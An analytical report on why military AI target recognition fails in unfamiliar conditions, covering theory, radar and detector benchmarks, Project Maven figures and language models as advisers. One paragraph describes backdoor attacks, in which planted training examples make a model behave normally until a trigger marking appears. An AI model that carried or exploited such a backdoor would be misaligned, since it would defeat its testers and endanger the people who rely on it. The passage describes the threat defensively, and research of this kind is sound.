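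Lipton and colleagues prove that the detection and false alarm rates carry over unchanged under pure label shift. The vehicle's kind affects the detector's output only through the picture, and pictures of each kind are distributed as before. This also gives a way to estimate the new base rate without any labels. If a is the share of all vehicles that set off an alarm, then

π = (a − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02).

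On the second road, 493 of the 20,000 vehicles (2.465%) set off an alarm, and the formula returns the correct base rate of 0.5%. But it would also return 0.5% for a road with no military vehicles if dust had raised the false alarm rate to 2.465%. The estimate is reliable only if nothing but the base rate has changed.

### A ceiling on the error in new conditions

Can anyone say in advance how badly a model will do elsewhere? The best-known answer is a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns models that sort inputs into two classes. The "source" is the set of conditions that supplied the training data, and the "target" is the set of conditions in which people use the model (so it has nothing to do with targets for attack). For any model h in a given family of models,

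target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

A held-out test estimates the source error. The divergence measures how different the source and target inputs are for models of this family. Two models in the family may disagree about pictures at one rate in the source and another in the target. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models, so it lies between 0 and 1. Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell whether each picture came from the source or the target. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence.

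The last term, λ, is the error in the source plus the error in the target for the single model that makes this sum smallest. Concept shift raises λ. Suppose the adopted truck makes up 10% of vehicles in both places, and is always civilian in the source and always military in the target. A model given only the picture must be wrong about these trucks in one place or the other, so λ is at least 10%, however good the training.

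The proof compares h with that best single model, h*. In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Moving to the target raises that rate by at most half the divergence. Where the two agree in the target, h is wrong only if h* is. Adding these up gives the theorem. With a source error of 3%, half the divergence at 20% and λ at 4%, the model's error in the target is at most 27%.

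An army preparing for a war that has not begun can make little use of this ceiling. Estimating the divergence requires pictures from the target, and estimating λ also requires correct labels for them, but the army has neither. Even if it had the pictures, the ceiling might be too high to rule anything out. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates how the divergence between the same two sets of data can be small for a simple family of classifiers and large for a more flexible one. A modern network can probably tell desert pictures from snowy ones almost perfectly, in which case half the divergence is close to 1 and the theorem allows any error rate.

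Ben-David and colleagues also add a margin because the divergence is estimated from a limited sample. The margin grows with the flexibility of the model family, measured by the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If that number is 1,000, which is modest, and there are 100,000 pictures from each place, the margin alone exceeds 100%.

Later work suggests that better methods cannot close this gap without further knowledge. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data can succeed only if the inputs are similar and some single model works well on both. Assuming covariate shift, where the correct label for each picture stays the same, does not replace either condition. A popular remedy gives more weight to training pictures that resemble the target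 pictures. The paper shows that this can greatly help in one task and do great harm in another, even though the available data look identical.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, measure the shift differently, by roughly how far the source examples would have to move to become the target examples. With ordinary training, their upper bound on the extra loss rises in proportion to this distance, and they give an example showing that no slower rise is possible in general. They also analyse methods that train a model to cope with a range of distributions around the source. These methods make the model less sensitive to a shift, but guarding against too wide a range reduces performance. Choosing the range well requires some knowledge of the shift's likely size or direction. An army may know, for example, that its next deployment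 will be colder, but not which vehicles the enemy will use.

### Shortcuts

The theorem treats a model as a black box, so it does not explain why particular models fail. One common reason is that the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not what the model is meant to recognise.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. The paper gives a similar explanation for a pneumonia detector that did poorly at new hospitals. The detector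 had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then make a fair guess from how common pneumonia was there.

Suppose that 98% of the tanks in a training set stand on sand and 98% of the trucks stand on tarmac. The rule "sand means tank" is right 98% of the time, and it will be about as accurate on held-out images from the same collection. If a rule based on the hull and turret is right only 95% of the time, training will favour the sand rule. In a town where everything stands on tarmac, the sand rule will miss every tank. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar cautionary tale, the old "tank legend", in which a network supposedly learned to recognise the weather in the photographs instead of the tanks. The legend is not a documented experiment, but researchers have since measured how much radar classifiers rely on the ground around a vehicle.

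The shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself. Standard networks of that time relied heavily on surface texture and largely ignored overall shape, so they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Camouflage paint and netting change a vehicle's texture more than its shape.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Shortcuts are only part of the explanation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways. They use "underspecification" to mean that many different models do equally well on the held-out test, and nothing in the training determines which of them the developers get.

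Suppose every military truck in the training data has both a gun mount and a coat of mud, and no civilian truck has either. A model gives weight a to the mount and weight b to the mud, and raises an alarm if the total is above 0.5. Any weights that add up to 1 produce a perfect score. The total for a clean military truck is just a, so a model with a = 0.7 raises the alarm and one with a = 0.3 does not. The held-out test contains no clean military trucks, so both models get the same perfect score on it.

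D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its rank on the pixelated pictures.

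The team repeated the exercise with ten copies of a medical model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of them had nearly identical confidence patterns on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. For an army, this means that a test score applies only to the particular trained model that was tested. If the supplier retrains the model and the new version gets the same score, it may still behave differently at a new front.

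### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Operators might hope to catch such failures by acting only when the model is highly confident. The way most classifiers calculate confidence makes this unreliable. A network first gives each class a score. With two classes, it then turns the gap g between the scores into a confidence of

1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a very common type of network whose scores form a surface of flat, joined panels. An input that moves far enough in any one direction ends up on a single panel and stays there. From then on the scores follow straight lines, and the gap between them keeps growing. If the gap is 2 at some point and doubles each time the distance doubles, confidence rises from 88% to 98% and then to 99.97%, although the input looks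 less and less like the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because a pixel's brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so no picture can be infinitely far from the training data. But the researchers cite many cases in which networks gave confident answers for images unlike those they were trained on. They also found that adding random noise images during training, and penalising the network for being confident about them, partly fixes the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) goes further. It adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the ordinary classes can then no longer approach 100% far from the training data.

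Both remedies deal with inputs very far from the training data. A new type of armoured car is much closer to the training pictures than random noise is, and neither proof covers it. The National Academies' committee concluded in 2023 that AI models cannot reliably detect when data are unfamiliar. Developers therefore build separate monitors to do this.

### How sharp is the drop?

Not everyone accepts that neural networks are brittle. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) tested five image classifiers on 1,000 photographs damaged in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked patches, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the damage increased, though more steeply in some cases than others. Many small blocked patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area.

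Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for a speech recogniser. On one set of clearly read text, it got 3% of words wrong, while people got 5% wrong. On speech with an Indian accent, its error rate was 23%, almost the same as the 22% for people. On recordings with simulated noise, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 31% for people. Lohn also objects that these systems were not very reliable even in familiar conditions. The best image classifiers of the time failed more than once in every hundred uses, while standards for critical equipment often require failure rates thousands of times lower.

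These were small tests of models that are now old, and the damage to the pictures increased in even steps. In war, conditions can change all at once, as when a unit moves from a desert to a snowy town. The people using the system then see a sudden drop in accuracy, even if accuracy falls gradually with the amount of change. A slow decline is also dangerous, because nobody may notice it.

### An opponent who adapts

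Enemies change their behavior to defeat an algorithm, but most research on distribution shift assumes that conditions do not change for that reason. Snow, as Lohn remarks, "will not change the way it falls" to defeat one. Lohn treats deliberate attack as partly a separate problem from brittleness. He argues that nobody calls cars brittle because someone who knows them can drain the brake fluid, and that laws discourage people from doing so. That argument is weaker in war, where the law permits camouflage and decoys and every army expects them.

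An opponent who adapts can lower a detector's accuracy from its average in testing to its level in the worst conditions. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in the open and 40% of those under nets. If one vehicle in ten is under a net, as in the test data, it finds 89.5% overall. Once the enemy covers every vehicle, it finds 40%. The enemy only has to notice which vehicles survive, and does not need to understand the software. If the model relies on a shortcut, removing the cue may be even easier than covering the vehicles.

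Opponents can also interfere with training. The National Academies' committee warns that camouflage and deception can corrupt both the data an army collects for training and the data its systems process in use. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular marking. Testers cannot check every possible trigger, so the model may pass its tests. Retraining on new battlefield data to keep up with changed conditions gives the enemy another chance to influence what the model learns.

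Adaptation can put civilians at risk too. If an army starts moving troops in a common civilian truck and its opponent retrains a detector to flag that truck, the detector will also flag civilians who drive it. If 60% of these trucks are military, 40% of the alarms will be false. Training on more pictures of the truck will not help unless something visible distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones.

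An army cannot collect data from a war that has not started, whereas a hospital or a delivery company can usually collect data from a new site before relying on a model there. The army can draw on exercises, its own past wars and other countries' wars, but none of these show how the next opponent will choose to fight. The gaps may also be simple. The National Academies' example is a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Once fighting begins, relevant data arrive quickly, but they come from places where units have already been, and they start to become outdated as soon as the enemy reacts.

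### Larger and more varied training sets

There is good evidence for part of the objection that accuracy falls this way only in small models with narrow training data, and that a model trained on billions of varied pictures will encounter little that is new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested this with *LAION-C*, a benchmark they built because older ones were no longer a fair test. The older benchmarks used distortions such as blur and artificial snow, which are now common in the pictures that developers collect from the web. *LAION-C* uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur there, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

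The study compared 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 people in a laboratory on distorted pictures. Accuracy fell steeply as the distortions grew stronger. One large model scored 99.8% on clean pictures, 45% on mosaics and 25% on pictures with stickers. But people found the pictures hard too, and the best models matched or beat the best human on most distortions. A few years earlier, people were far better than models at this kind of task. Stronger models have replaced those in the study, so a general claim that machines cope worse than people with strange pictures is out of date.

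Adding more data helps only modestly, though. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and Plesner (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures in six ways, including random changes, masks and changes of style, and measured how often this made a model fail. Ten times more data reduced failures by 3.2% on average. At that rate, going from the smallest training set to the largest would cut failures by only about 13%. A model ten times larger reduced them by 13.4% on average. Some models trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on far more.

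Variety seems to help mainly by making the test conditions familiar. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) studied CLIP, a model known for recognising objects in drawings and sculptures as well as in photographs. When the researchers trained new versions of it, adding such artworks to the training data nearly doubled performance on artworks, while adding ordinary photographs helped much less. Similarly, after Li, Klein and colleagues trained their large model on the new distortions, its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

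An army can therefore expect real gains in accuracy under changes that it can foresee and photograph, such as fog, snow, worn paint, unusual angles or a noisy sensor. It has to collect much of the training imagery itself, since the web contains few radar images of tanks. Underspecification also persists to some extent in models trained on very large datasets. D'Amour and colleagues retrained 30 copies of a model that had first learned from 300 million images. The copies' scores on the standard test varied by only 0.1 points, but their scores on pictures with altered contrast varied by 1.9 points.

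More data do not remove the base-rate problem. A better model may have a lower false alarm rate, which raises precision, but on a road where one vehicle in 200 is military, even a 0.5% rate would leave about half the alarms false. A larger archive also cannot show what an enemy will do next to defeat the model.

With concept shift, a larger archive can make a model less accurate. Suppose an army has 100,000 old pictures of the adopted truck, 1% of them military, and 1,000 new ones, 60% of them military. A model trained on all of them will learn that about 1.6% of such trucks are military. With only 1,000 old pictures, it would learn 30.5%, which is much closer to the current share. Ben-David and colleagues also studied this situation, and their remedy is to give the new examples more weight. If the new pictures carry 90% of the weight, the model learns a share of about 54%. Too much weight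 on a small sample makes the result erratic, so the best balance depends on how many new examples there are and how far conditions have moved. Someone also has to label the new pictures correctly during the fighting.

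## Tests of target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Armed forces have published very few measurements of how well target recognition works in unfamiliar conditions. The two best-known sets of figures come from a general's remarks and a news feature, and neither came with a description of the test. Researchers using public data have more carefully measured how much performance drops in unfamiliar conditions, and for radar images they have found the cause of part of the drop.

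### What the US military has disclosed

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when the sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

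The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence in its own answers, so these numbers do not show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The report gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, no number of images and no definition of a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which change hurt performance most. The program was clearly overconfident, though, and an operator who relied on its confidence would have accepted most of its mistakes.

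Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that brittleness arises when too many training images come from one vantage point. Carmakers can fix this by photographing more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side.

York's *NYT* (2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, repeats Bloomberg's figures comparing Project Maven with people. According to those figures, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven is closer to 60% and drops to 30% in snow. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduced the opening of Bloomberg's feature at the end of February 2024, so the figures describe software that is now nearly three years old.

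*Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the system's success rate dropped in other environments. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, mentions that it had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were selected for use in Ukraine.

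None of these accounts gives the number of images behind the percentages. If the snow test had 20 pictures and Maven got six right, its true rate in snow could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. It is also unclear whether the 60% includes the snowy pictures. If it does, and a quarter of the pictures were snowy, Maven's rate on the others would have been 70%. Most importantly, the accounts omit the soldiers' score in snow, which may have dropped too.

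"Correctly identify a tank" could mean finding one in a large scene or naming a vehicle that someone has already marked. If it means finding one, the number of false alarms matters as much as the 60%. The nearest thing to a public figure on false alarms is much older. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections during its early use in Somalia were wrong.

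No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public, and officials have talked about speed instead. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven's image recognition. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told reporters that the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80%, Defense One reported. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, he gave the same number as the progress he could describe "at the unclassified level". Whitworth credited better models for some of the gain, and a faster system may also be more accurate, but the 80% figure does not measure accuracy.

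### Two collections of radar images

Researchers can study target recognition more closely with public radar data, because they can alter the images and retrain the networks. They use small square images called "chips", each containing one vehicle, and call the echoes from the surrounding ground and plants "clutter".

MSTAR's ten vehicles include the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck. Its standard test hardly changes the conditions from those in training. The radar points 17° below the horizontal in the training images and 15° below in the test images. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

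The ground around a vehicle reveals much about its type because, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains, the image chips of one vehicle type often all have the same background. Specialists have known about this problem for two decades. Shaya cites papers from 2004 and 2005 in which Schumacher and co-authors found that several recognition methods scored high by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark.

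Peng and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, measured how much networks depend on this clutter. They kept each vehicle and its shadow, and replaced the rest of the test chip with other ground recorded by the same radar. Six networks had scored between 96% and 98%, and their scores fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. When the researchers left the vehicle unchanged and only made the original clutter about twice or half as strong, the scores fell by 24 to 73 points.

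As a remedy, the team made copies of the training chips with blank space or random noise in place of the clutter, and penalised a network whenever its internal features for a copy differed from those for the original. After this training, the six networks' accuracy fell by at most 5 points on new ground.

ATRNet-STAR was designed to be a harder and more varied collection of radar images. It covers 40 models of cars, vans, buses, trucks and special vehicles in five scenes, at depression angles (the angle at which the radar looks down) of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The public release has 97,375 image chips. Because all the vehicles are civilian, researchers can use the collection to study how radar recognition fails, but not to measure how often a network would confuse a bus with a missile launcher.

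Its standard test splits the chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, which probably puts near-duplicates in both sets.

### Scores with the vehicle removed

Shaya tested how much of the accuracy on these two collections comes from the vehicle by training ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, on altered chips. In one version a black square covers the vehicle, and in another everything outside the square is black. The square is the same size in every chip of a given test, so it cannot reveal how large the vehicle is. The network is trained and tested on the same kind of chip. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

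| Standard test | Whole chip | Vehicle hidden | Background hidden | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square was 96 pixels wide in a 128-pixel chip, which left only a thin frame of ground, and the network still named the absent vehicle correctly nearly three times out of four. Position explains very little of the result on ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always in the middle of the chip and their position might have been a clue. A network given only the position of the square scored 5.2%.

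These scores show how much information the background contains, but not how much of it a network uses when given the whole chip, because the vehicle alone is also enough for a high score. Peng and colleagues tested this on MSTAR by swapping the backgrounds and found that their networks depended heavily on the clutter.

The squares also separate vehicle from ground only crudely. On ATRNet-STAR the typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, but the square is 80 pixels wide, so more than two thirds of what remains in the "background hidden" chips is still ground. The tip of a long radar shadow may also extend beyond a square meant to hide the vehicle. An earlier MSTAR study that excluded shadows as well as vehicles got just over 40% accuracy from clutter alone, which is four times chance but far below 73%. Either the shadows or the newer network could account for the difference.

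### A change of scene

In ATRNet-STAR's second official test, the network trains on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then has to recognise the same vehicle models among factories, city streets and woodland. These backgrounds are absent from the training data, so they cannot help the network identify the vehicles.

| | New chips from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
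| Background hidden | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Vehicle hidden | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 percentage points, with gains in all three, so the unfamiliar ground had been causing errors. This brought an ordinary network close to the best published result of this kind on the test, 33.6%, without any improvement to the network itself.

But the background explains only a small part of the 74-point drop in accuracy on whole chips, since hiding it recovered only 8 points. Some ground was still visible inside the square, and the vehicle's own image may have changed, since walls and trees add echoes and a shadow looks different on rough ground. The training data were also limited, with 29 of the 40 models appearing only on sandstone. Shaya did not separate these causes.

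This also limits how much training a network to ignore clutter can help, though it worked well on MSTAR. Peng and colleagues moved an unchanged image of the vehicle onto new ground. When a real vehicle moves to new ground, its own image may change too, and this training does not prepare the network for that.

Shaya found that a model with wider training on radar extracted even more from the background. SARATR-X is a foundation model, trained on a broad collection of about 180,000 radar images so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 6 and 4 points above the network first trained on photographs. The two models scored almost the same on whole chips, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

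On new scenes, SARATR-X correctly identified 16.8% of targets from whole image chips and 26.1% with the background hidden. The benchmark's creators had ranked it slightly above ConvNeXt on this test, while Shaya ranked it below, so which model does better seems to depend on details of the training. SARATR-X learned by filling in missing patches of radar images, which may have made it good at modelling terrain. That explanation is untested, and other radar foundation models could behave differently.

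### New angles

The Air Force trial changed the viewing angle and other conditions together. Shaya isolated the effect of angle more closely by training networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four depression angles, then testing them at the angles left out. Each network was trained on 230 chips per vehicle model, regardless of how many angles the chips came from.

Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new chips from the same angle.

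Accuracy depended on the angles themselves as well as the gap between them. A network trained at 45° scored 71.9% at 30° but only 41.6% at 60°, though both angles are 15° away. It did better at 15°, with 47.4%, even though that angle is twice as far from 45° as 60° is. Targets in steep views are hard to recognize after training at any other angle, perhaps because shadows and strong echoes change fastest there. The 26% average for the largest gap comes from just two cases, training at 15° and testing at 60°, and the reverse.

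Spreading the same number of chips over more angles did not help. In the test at 45°, a network trained only on chips from 30° scored 71.0%, while one trained on half from 30° and half from 15° scored 63.9%. An army with a fixed number of collection flights would therefore do best to fly them close to the angle it expects to use, if it knows that angle. The result might differ with far more chips at every angle.

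### Gaps in a reference library

Recognition systems in service usually compare images with a reference library, and no library has every vehicle from every angle. Shaya imitated such gaps by training networks on images taken from two angles. The training data showed 30 of the 40 vehicle models from both angles and the other ten from only the first. Shaya rotated the groups so that every vehicle model was among the ten at some point. The table shows accuracy at the second angle.

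| First angle, second angle | No model has training chips there | The ten models without chips there | The thirty models with chips there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15°, 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15°, 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Filling in most of the library made recognition worse for the vehicles still missing from it. With the largest gap, the network labeled 89.5% of their chips as one of the thirty well-covered models, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, associating steep views with those thirty models because only they appeared at the steep angle in training.

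If the effect carries over to military libraries, the consequences depend on which vehicles the library covers poorly. If an army has pictures of ordinary trucks from every angle but of a new missile launcher from only one side, its software will tend to misidentify the launcher as a truck when it is seen from other sides. A library that is complete for enemy vehicles but patchy for local civilian ones is more dangerous, because the software will tend to misidentify civilian vehicles as military. The operator would have little reason to suspect either problem, since the system does well on everything the library covers.

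Shaya proposes a check that does not require a better network. The angle of each new image is known, so the system can calculate how far it is from the angle of the nearest reference image for every candidate vehicle, and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large. The paper describes the errors as confident but reports only the labels the network assigned, not its confidence scores, so it is unclear whether a confidence threshold would catch some of them.

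### Detectors for ordinary cameras

Chips make recognition easier because someone has already found the vehicle. A detector has to search a larger picture and draw a box around each object. Its usual score, average precision, counts a box as correct only if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. The score combines the detection rate and precision over all possible alarm thresholds, so a score of 30 out of 100 does not mean that the detector finds 30% of the objects.

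In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on new military footage. The team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO and several European partners, including arms companies. The footage shows people, civilian vehicles and Soviet-designed armour such as the T-72 at a military site in France and a test ground in Norway. It is not public, so no detector can have been trained on it.

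The best detector scored 29.3. On a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone pictures of Chinese cities raised one model's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1, but lowered its score on ground views from 26.9 to 18.9.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that detectors still need training on military images. That is plausible, but they did not train any detector on their own footage for comparison, so the low scores could be partly due to the footage being hard. All the aerial views came from France and all the ground views from Norway, so the effect of viewpoint can't be separated from the effect of location.

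The scoring was harsh on detectors that left out the barrels of tank guns. The people who drew the correct boxes included the barrels, but detectors trained on civilian vehicles sometimes did not. A box that covers everything but the barrel might overlap the correct box by 70%. It would then pass five of the ten overlap thresholds in the stricter score and fail the other five, even though a soldier would say the detector had found the tank.

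In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) directly compared how well landmine detectors work on familiar and unfamiliar ground. They trained 35 versions of nine detector families on pictures from Italy, then tested them on new pictures from Italy and the United States. The pictures showed two types of inert or replica mines lying on the surface. All 35 detectors did worse on the pictures from the United States, but by very different amounts.

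| Detector | Score in Italy | Score in the US | Share of mines found, Italy | Share of mines found, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8 | 47.0 | 85% | 40% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0 | 79.9 | 81% | 68% |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 78.8 | 18.7 | 70% | 18% |

YOLOv12-Small had the best score in Italy but came fifteenth in the United States. Larger versions of the same detector did not reliably perform better in the new location. Each version was trained only once, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

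Even the American scores may overstate performance. About 81% of the American pictures contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test pictures. Precision would probably be lower on a real survey, where most pictures show empty ground.

Lekhak and colleagues also found that a clerical error had exaggerated the drop in the original version of this dataset. Its makers had swapped the code numbers of the two mine types in the American labels. With the old labels, five detectors of one family averaged 69.4 in Italy and 10.1 in the United States, which made them look almost useless abroad. Correcting only the swap, without changing the detectors' predictions, raised the American average to 35.0. After the team corrected all the labels and retrained the detectors, a large drop remained, from 87.5 in Italy to 42.9 in the United States.

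The drop in performance also varies with the kind of change. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) tested six detectors after moving them between climate zones, between floods in India and the United States, and between four hurricanes. They measured the drop as a percentage of the score in familiar conditions.

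Detectors trained on data from one place or event lost 7% to 56% of their score across climate zones, 51% to 93% across the floods and 53% to 86% across the hurricanes. One detector scored 25.5 when trained and tested on American floods, but 1.8 when the training and test countries differed. Two newer detectors that had learned from images paired with text generally lost less than the others.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the original scores. One detector with the smallest loss, 7%, fell from 10.8 to 10.0 on a scale of 100, so it was stable but poor in both places.

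Training on several hurricanes helped. One detector's loss on Hurricane Florence shrank from 53% to 25% when it trained on the other three together. More angles brought no gain in the radar test, possibly because Shaya kept the number of chips fixed. Al-Emadi and colleagues appear to have pooled the data, which would have given their detectors more examples as well as more variety.

### From public tests to classified systems

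The sizes of these drops cannot be applied to Maven or any other system in service. Armed forces have larger collections of military images, and they can combine radar, video and intercepted signals. Shaya used only the brightness of each radar echo and discarded other information a military radar may record. On the other hand, nobody in these tests tried to hide the vehicles with decoys or camouflage nets, and no enemy had studied the detector.

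None of the tests from 2025 and 2026 measures how often a detector mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. The ATRNet-STAR vehicles are all civilian, the European study put tanks and family cars into a single class called "vehicle", and the other two benchmarks concern mines and satellite images for civilian uses. The false alarm rate among civilian vehicles is the measure that bears most directly on the law of war's principle of distinction, and it has to come from the armed forces' own tests.

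Outsiders have little access to secret military data. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests, as Kraus notes. The methods used in the public tests would still work on secret data. Training once with the vehicle hidden and once with the background hidden adds two training runs, and testing on a site absent from the training data adds none.

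*Sensing the Threat* (2026), by the US think tank SCSP, is more confident, arguing that computer vision for image analysis is technically mature but held back by slow institutions. Its two examples of proven uses are detecting changes from a known baseline and monitoring objects over time. Comparing an airfield with last week's picture of it is much easier for software than identifying a vehicle in a place absent from its training data, so SCSP could be right about those uses and the drops in recognition could also be real.

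Whether a drop matters also depends on how well people do on the same pictures. The radar, mine and satellite benchmarks have no human scores. Trained analysts might also struggle to tell which of 40 vehicle models a radar chip shows. If so, 23% would look less bad. A fair comparison would give people the same pictures, time and background information as the software, and report their results separately for each condition.

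Maven's 30% score in snow is not enough to tell whether the software is a burden in winter or more useful than it was in the desert, without the soldiers' detection rate in the same conditions. Suppose the Maven figures are also detection rates, and that soldiers and software miss tanks independently of each other. If soldiers still find 84% of tanks in snow, the two together find 1 − 0.16 × 0.70 = 89%, so Maven adds 5 points. If snow cuts the soldiers' rate to 40%, the two together find 1 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 58%, so Maven adds 18 points. The gain would be smaller if snow hid the same tanks from both, and the soldiers would still have to deal with the false alarms.

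## Language models as advisers in crises and planning

The Maven Smart System grew out of object detection but now also includes a language model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools in that war synthesised intelligence, helped to prioritise targets and built strike packages. The article predicts that armed forces will next adopt AI agents, which take actions themselves, for work from logistics to offensive cyber operations. *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) describes a drive to speed up the use of AI in every mission area.

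Advice is harder to test than object recognition because experts often disagree about the right answer. They disagree, for example, about whether a navy should answer a blockade with force. Researchers therefore record which options a model recommends, how often, and what makes the recommendation change, rather than simply counting errors.

### Slant in the written record

Because a language model learns by predicting the next word, it tends to reproduce the balance of views in its training text. Suppose 900 of 1,000 accounts of a border war come from one side's press. A model that has learned them well will complete "The war began when" with that side's version about nine times in ten, even if the other version is true.

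Much training text comes from the public web, where English dominates. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, the next most common language, at 6.0%. The shares in training data may differ. But Common Crawl, whose web archive developers have used to build many training sets, acknowledges that the archive has too much English. It began a project in December 2024 to reduce the imbalance.

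Language models know less about places that their training text covers poorly. In *TiEBe*, Almeida (2025) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions. Scores correlated above 0.7 with measures of a country's development, such as the human development index. The best models may be closing the gap for well-documented countries such as Poland. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) gave eight models questions from Poland's school-leaving history exam. Six scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on global history, but the top two showed almost no difference. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models omit or invent events from under-represented regions, and an army may well have to fight in one of them.

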